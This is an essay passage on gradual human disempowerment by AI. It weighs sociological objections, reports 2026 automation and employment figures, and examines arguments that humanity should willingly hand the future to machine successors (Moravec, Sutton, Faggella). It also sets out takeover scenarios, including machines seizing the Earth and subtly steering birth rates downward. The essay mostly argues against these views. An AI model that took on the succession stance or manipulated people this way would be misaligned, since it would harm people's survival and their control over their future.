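The sociological objection is that people notice when they are losing influence and fight back. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, each loss of influence leads to another, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks history rarely works like that. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

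Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A widespread belief that AI was about to make people irrelevant could likewise produce strikes, bans or new political parties well before that happened. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". It might save people's influence, but he expects serious conflict, so the possibility is more a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth than a reassurance.

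Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would have to resist in every area at once, since whoever gained economic power could use it to influence politics and culture. They add that countries would fear falling behind rivals that automated faster. Their argument seems right about a country acting alone. It is less convincing about the early stages, when workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government, and the paper gives no estimate of how quickly those powers would weaken.

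A different objection is that obedient AI systems could warn people that they were losing influence. If every citizen had a capable and loyal adviser, millions of people could ask how to keep their influence and get good answers. However, knowing what to do doesn't solve the problem if the solution requires everyone to act together. For example, a company's loyal adviser might correctly say that the company could survive only by replacing its staff.

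How well people are treated evidently depends partly on compassion and political habit, not only on their usefulness. States needed peasants for thousands of years and mostly treated them badly, while many countries now spend heavily on people with severe disabilities who will never pay tax or serve in an army. But the people who pay for this care do so voluntarily, or at least vote for it. If they lost their influence, they could still care about one another but no longer have the means to act on it.

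### Work at the end of 2026

The economic displacement that the argument predicts should appear first in work that people can do on a computer. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

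Employment has changed far less. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI.

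AI agents could affect hiring suddenly, even though a freelance project is much smaller than a job and an agent that fails more than half the time needs someone to check its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and checking an AI's attempt costs $100. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, trying it first and hiring the freelancer when it fails costs $685 on average, so clients would just hire the freelancer. At 41.3 percent, the same approach costs about $452. Trying the AI first saves money once its success rate passes about 17 percent. Agents went from far below that rate to far above it in about a year, and employment statistics may not show the effect yet.

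Good wages would not be much reassurance either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Suppose a product takes ten tasks to make and a worker can do one task a day, so 100 workers make 10 units a day, or a tenth of a unit each. When machines take over eight of the tasks, the same workers can make 50 units a day, or half a unit each, and their pay can rise fivefold. Now suppose the machines learn a ninth task but have capacity for only 60 units a day. The last task then needs only 60 workers, and the other 40 can only make whole units by hand, at a tenth of a unit each per day. Competition for jobs pulls everyone's pay back to where it began, even though one task in ten still needs a person.

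In a Guardian article described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete*, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, predicted that companies would freeze hiring because they expected better AI workers the next year. November's weak hiring fits that prediction, but companies stop hiring for many other reasons, and one month proves little. Koçak and colleagues compare the views of OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated and whether the damage will correct itself without government action. The 2026 figures cannot settle either question.

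### Machines as heirs

Some people would not object to being replaced by something good enough. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots able to continue human culture would leave human DNA "out of a job" (quoted on organism.earth). He did not mean this as a warning. He expected intelligent machines to learn people's skills, share their goals and values, and be "children of our minds" (quoted in The Futurist, 1999).

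In the Wired interview, Moravec says that humanity will not last long once machines in space want the Earth's matter, and that the takeover will be "swift and painless". When Platt calls this the demise of the human race, Moravec replies that robots would not make people extinct any more than children do their parents. He adds that sooner or later an asteroid, a disease or a change in the Sun will destroy anything that stays as it is, and that only very different beings will survive. He expects no coercion, because people would buy a cleaning robot, then a cleverer one, then one that talks and seems to care about them.

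Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is practically inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He sees the change from life that copies itself to life that someone designs as a great stage in the history of the universe. He thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

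Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, is more demanding. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it determine the future rather than humanity. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Faggella fears that the current race between companies will produce something unworthy, and favours international coordination to prevent this.

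A willing handover still requires premises 1 and 2, since its supporters want superintelligent machines that decide for themselves what comes next. It doesn't require premise 3, because the machines could be either kind or indifferent, and consent replaces premises 5 and 6. Whether it requires premise 4 depends on who consents.

Many people found the idea appalling. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose described some of its ideas as "horrific". Several arguments support their reaction.

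Sutton's four reasons concern what will happen, and something can be inevitable without being good. The fourth is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people do not run most governments. Even if succession is certain in the long run, delaying it by a few centuries would matter to everyone alive during that time.

The comparison with children holds only if the machines resemble their makers. Systems that learn from human writing do inherit something from people, and Moravec expected a good character to last because a reputation for decency is useful among beings that live forever. But values may not survive repeated redesign, and by the hundredth generation the machines might have nothing in common with people except a shared history. If they felt nothing, they would be the society that I. J. Good thought pointless. Faggella's requirement of consciousness addresses this in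 principle, but there is no test for machine consciousness that most researchers accept.

### Is an heir still a rival?

Children seldom need their parents to die in order to grow up, and they usually inherit the house after a natural death. A superintelligence that waited in the same way would not compete with anyone now living. If people freely chose to have only half as many children as it takes to replace themselves, a population of eight billion would fall to almost none in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. A machine that could use the rest of the solar system in the meantime would lose very little by waiting that long.

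Moravec's heirs take the Earth while people are still living on it, and keep a record or a simulation of its former inhabitants. To anyone who wants to go on living, they are as much rivals as a machine that makes paperclips. They are not rivals to someone who cares more about the machines' future than about staying alive, because that person loses nothing by this. The heirs' merits might make the loss less bad for the universe, but the people who wanted to go on living would still have lost their place to live.

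Supporters of succession also cannot consent on the neighbour's behalf. Moravec's reply that everyone may choose which robots to buy covers only the buyers. When Platt asked about people who did not welcome this kind of progress, Moravec said, "they'll get used to it!" The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy almost the same thing, saying he expected the changes to come gradually and people to adjust. They may be right, but adjusting to the changes would not show that they were harmless, because people also get used to things that harm them.

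Gradual change makes it harder to tell whether anyone has consented. In the passage that troubled Joy, Theodore Kaczynski imagined a humane elite using propaganda and other methods to lower the birth rate until most of humanity had died out. Machines that wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company could lower it more gently, perhaps without intending to. A population that chose to have no children under those conditions would, in one sense, have made its own decision. Judging how free that decision was would require knowing what people would have wanted without the machines' influence, and by then there might be nobody left who had lived without it.
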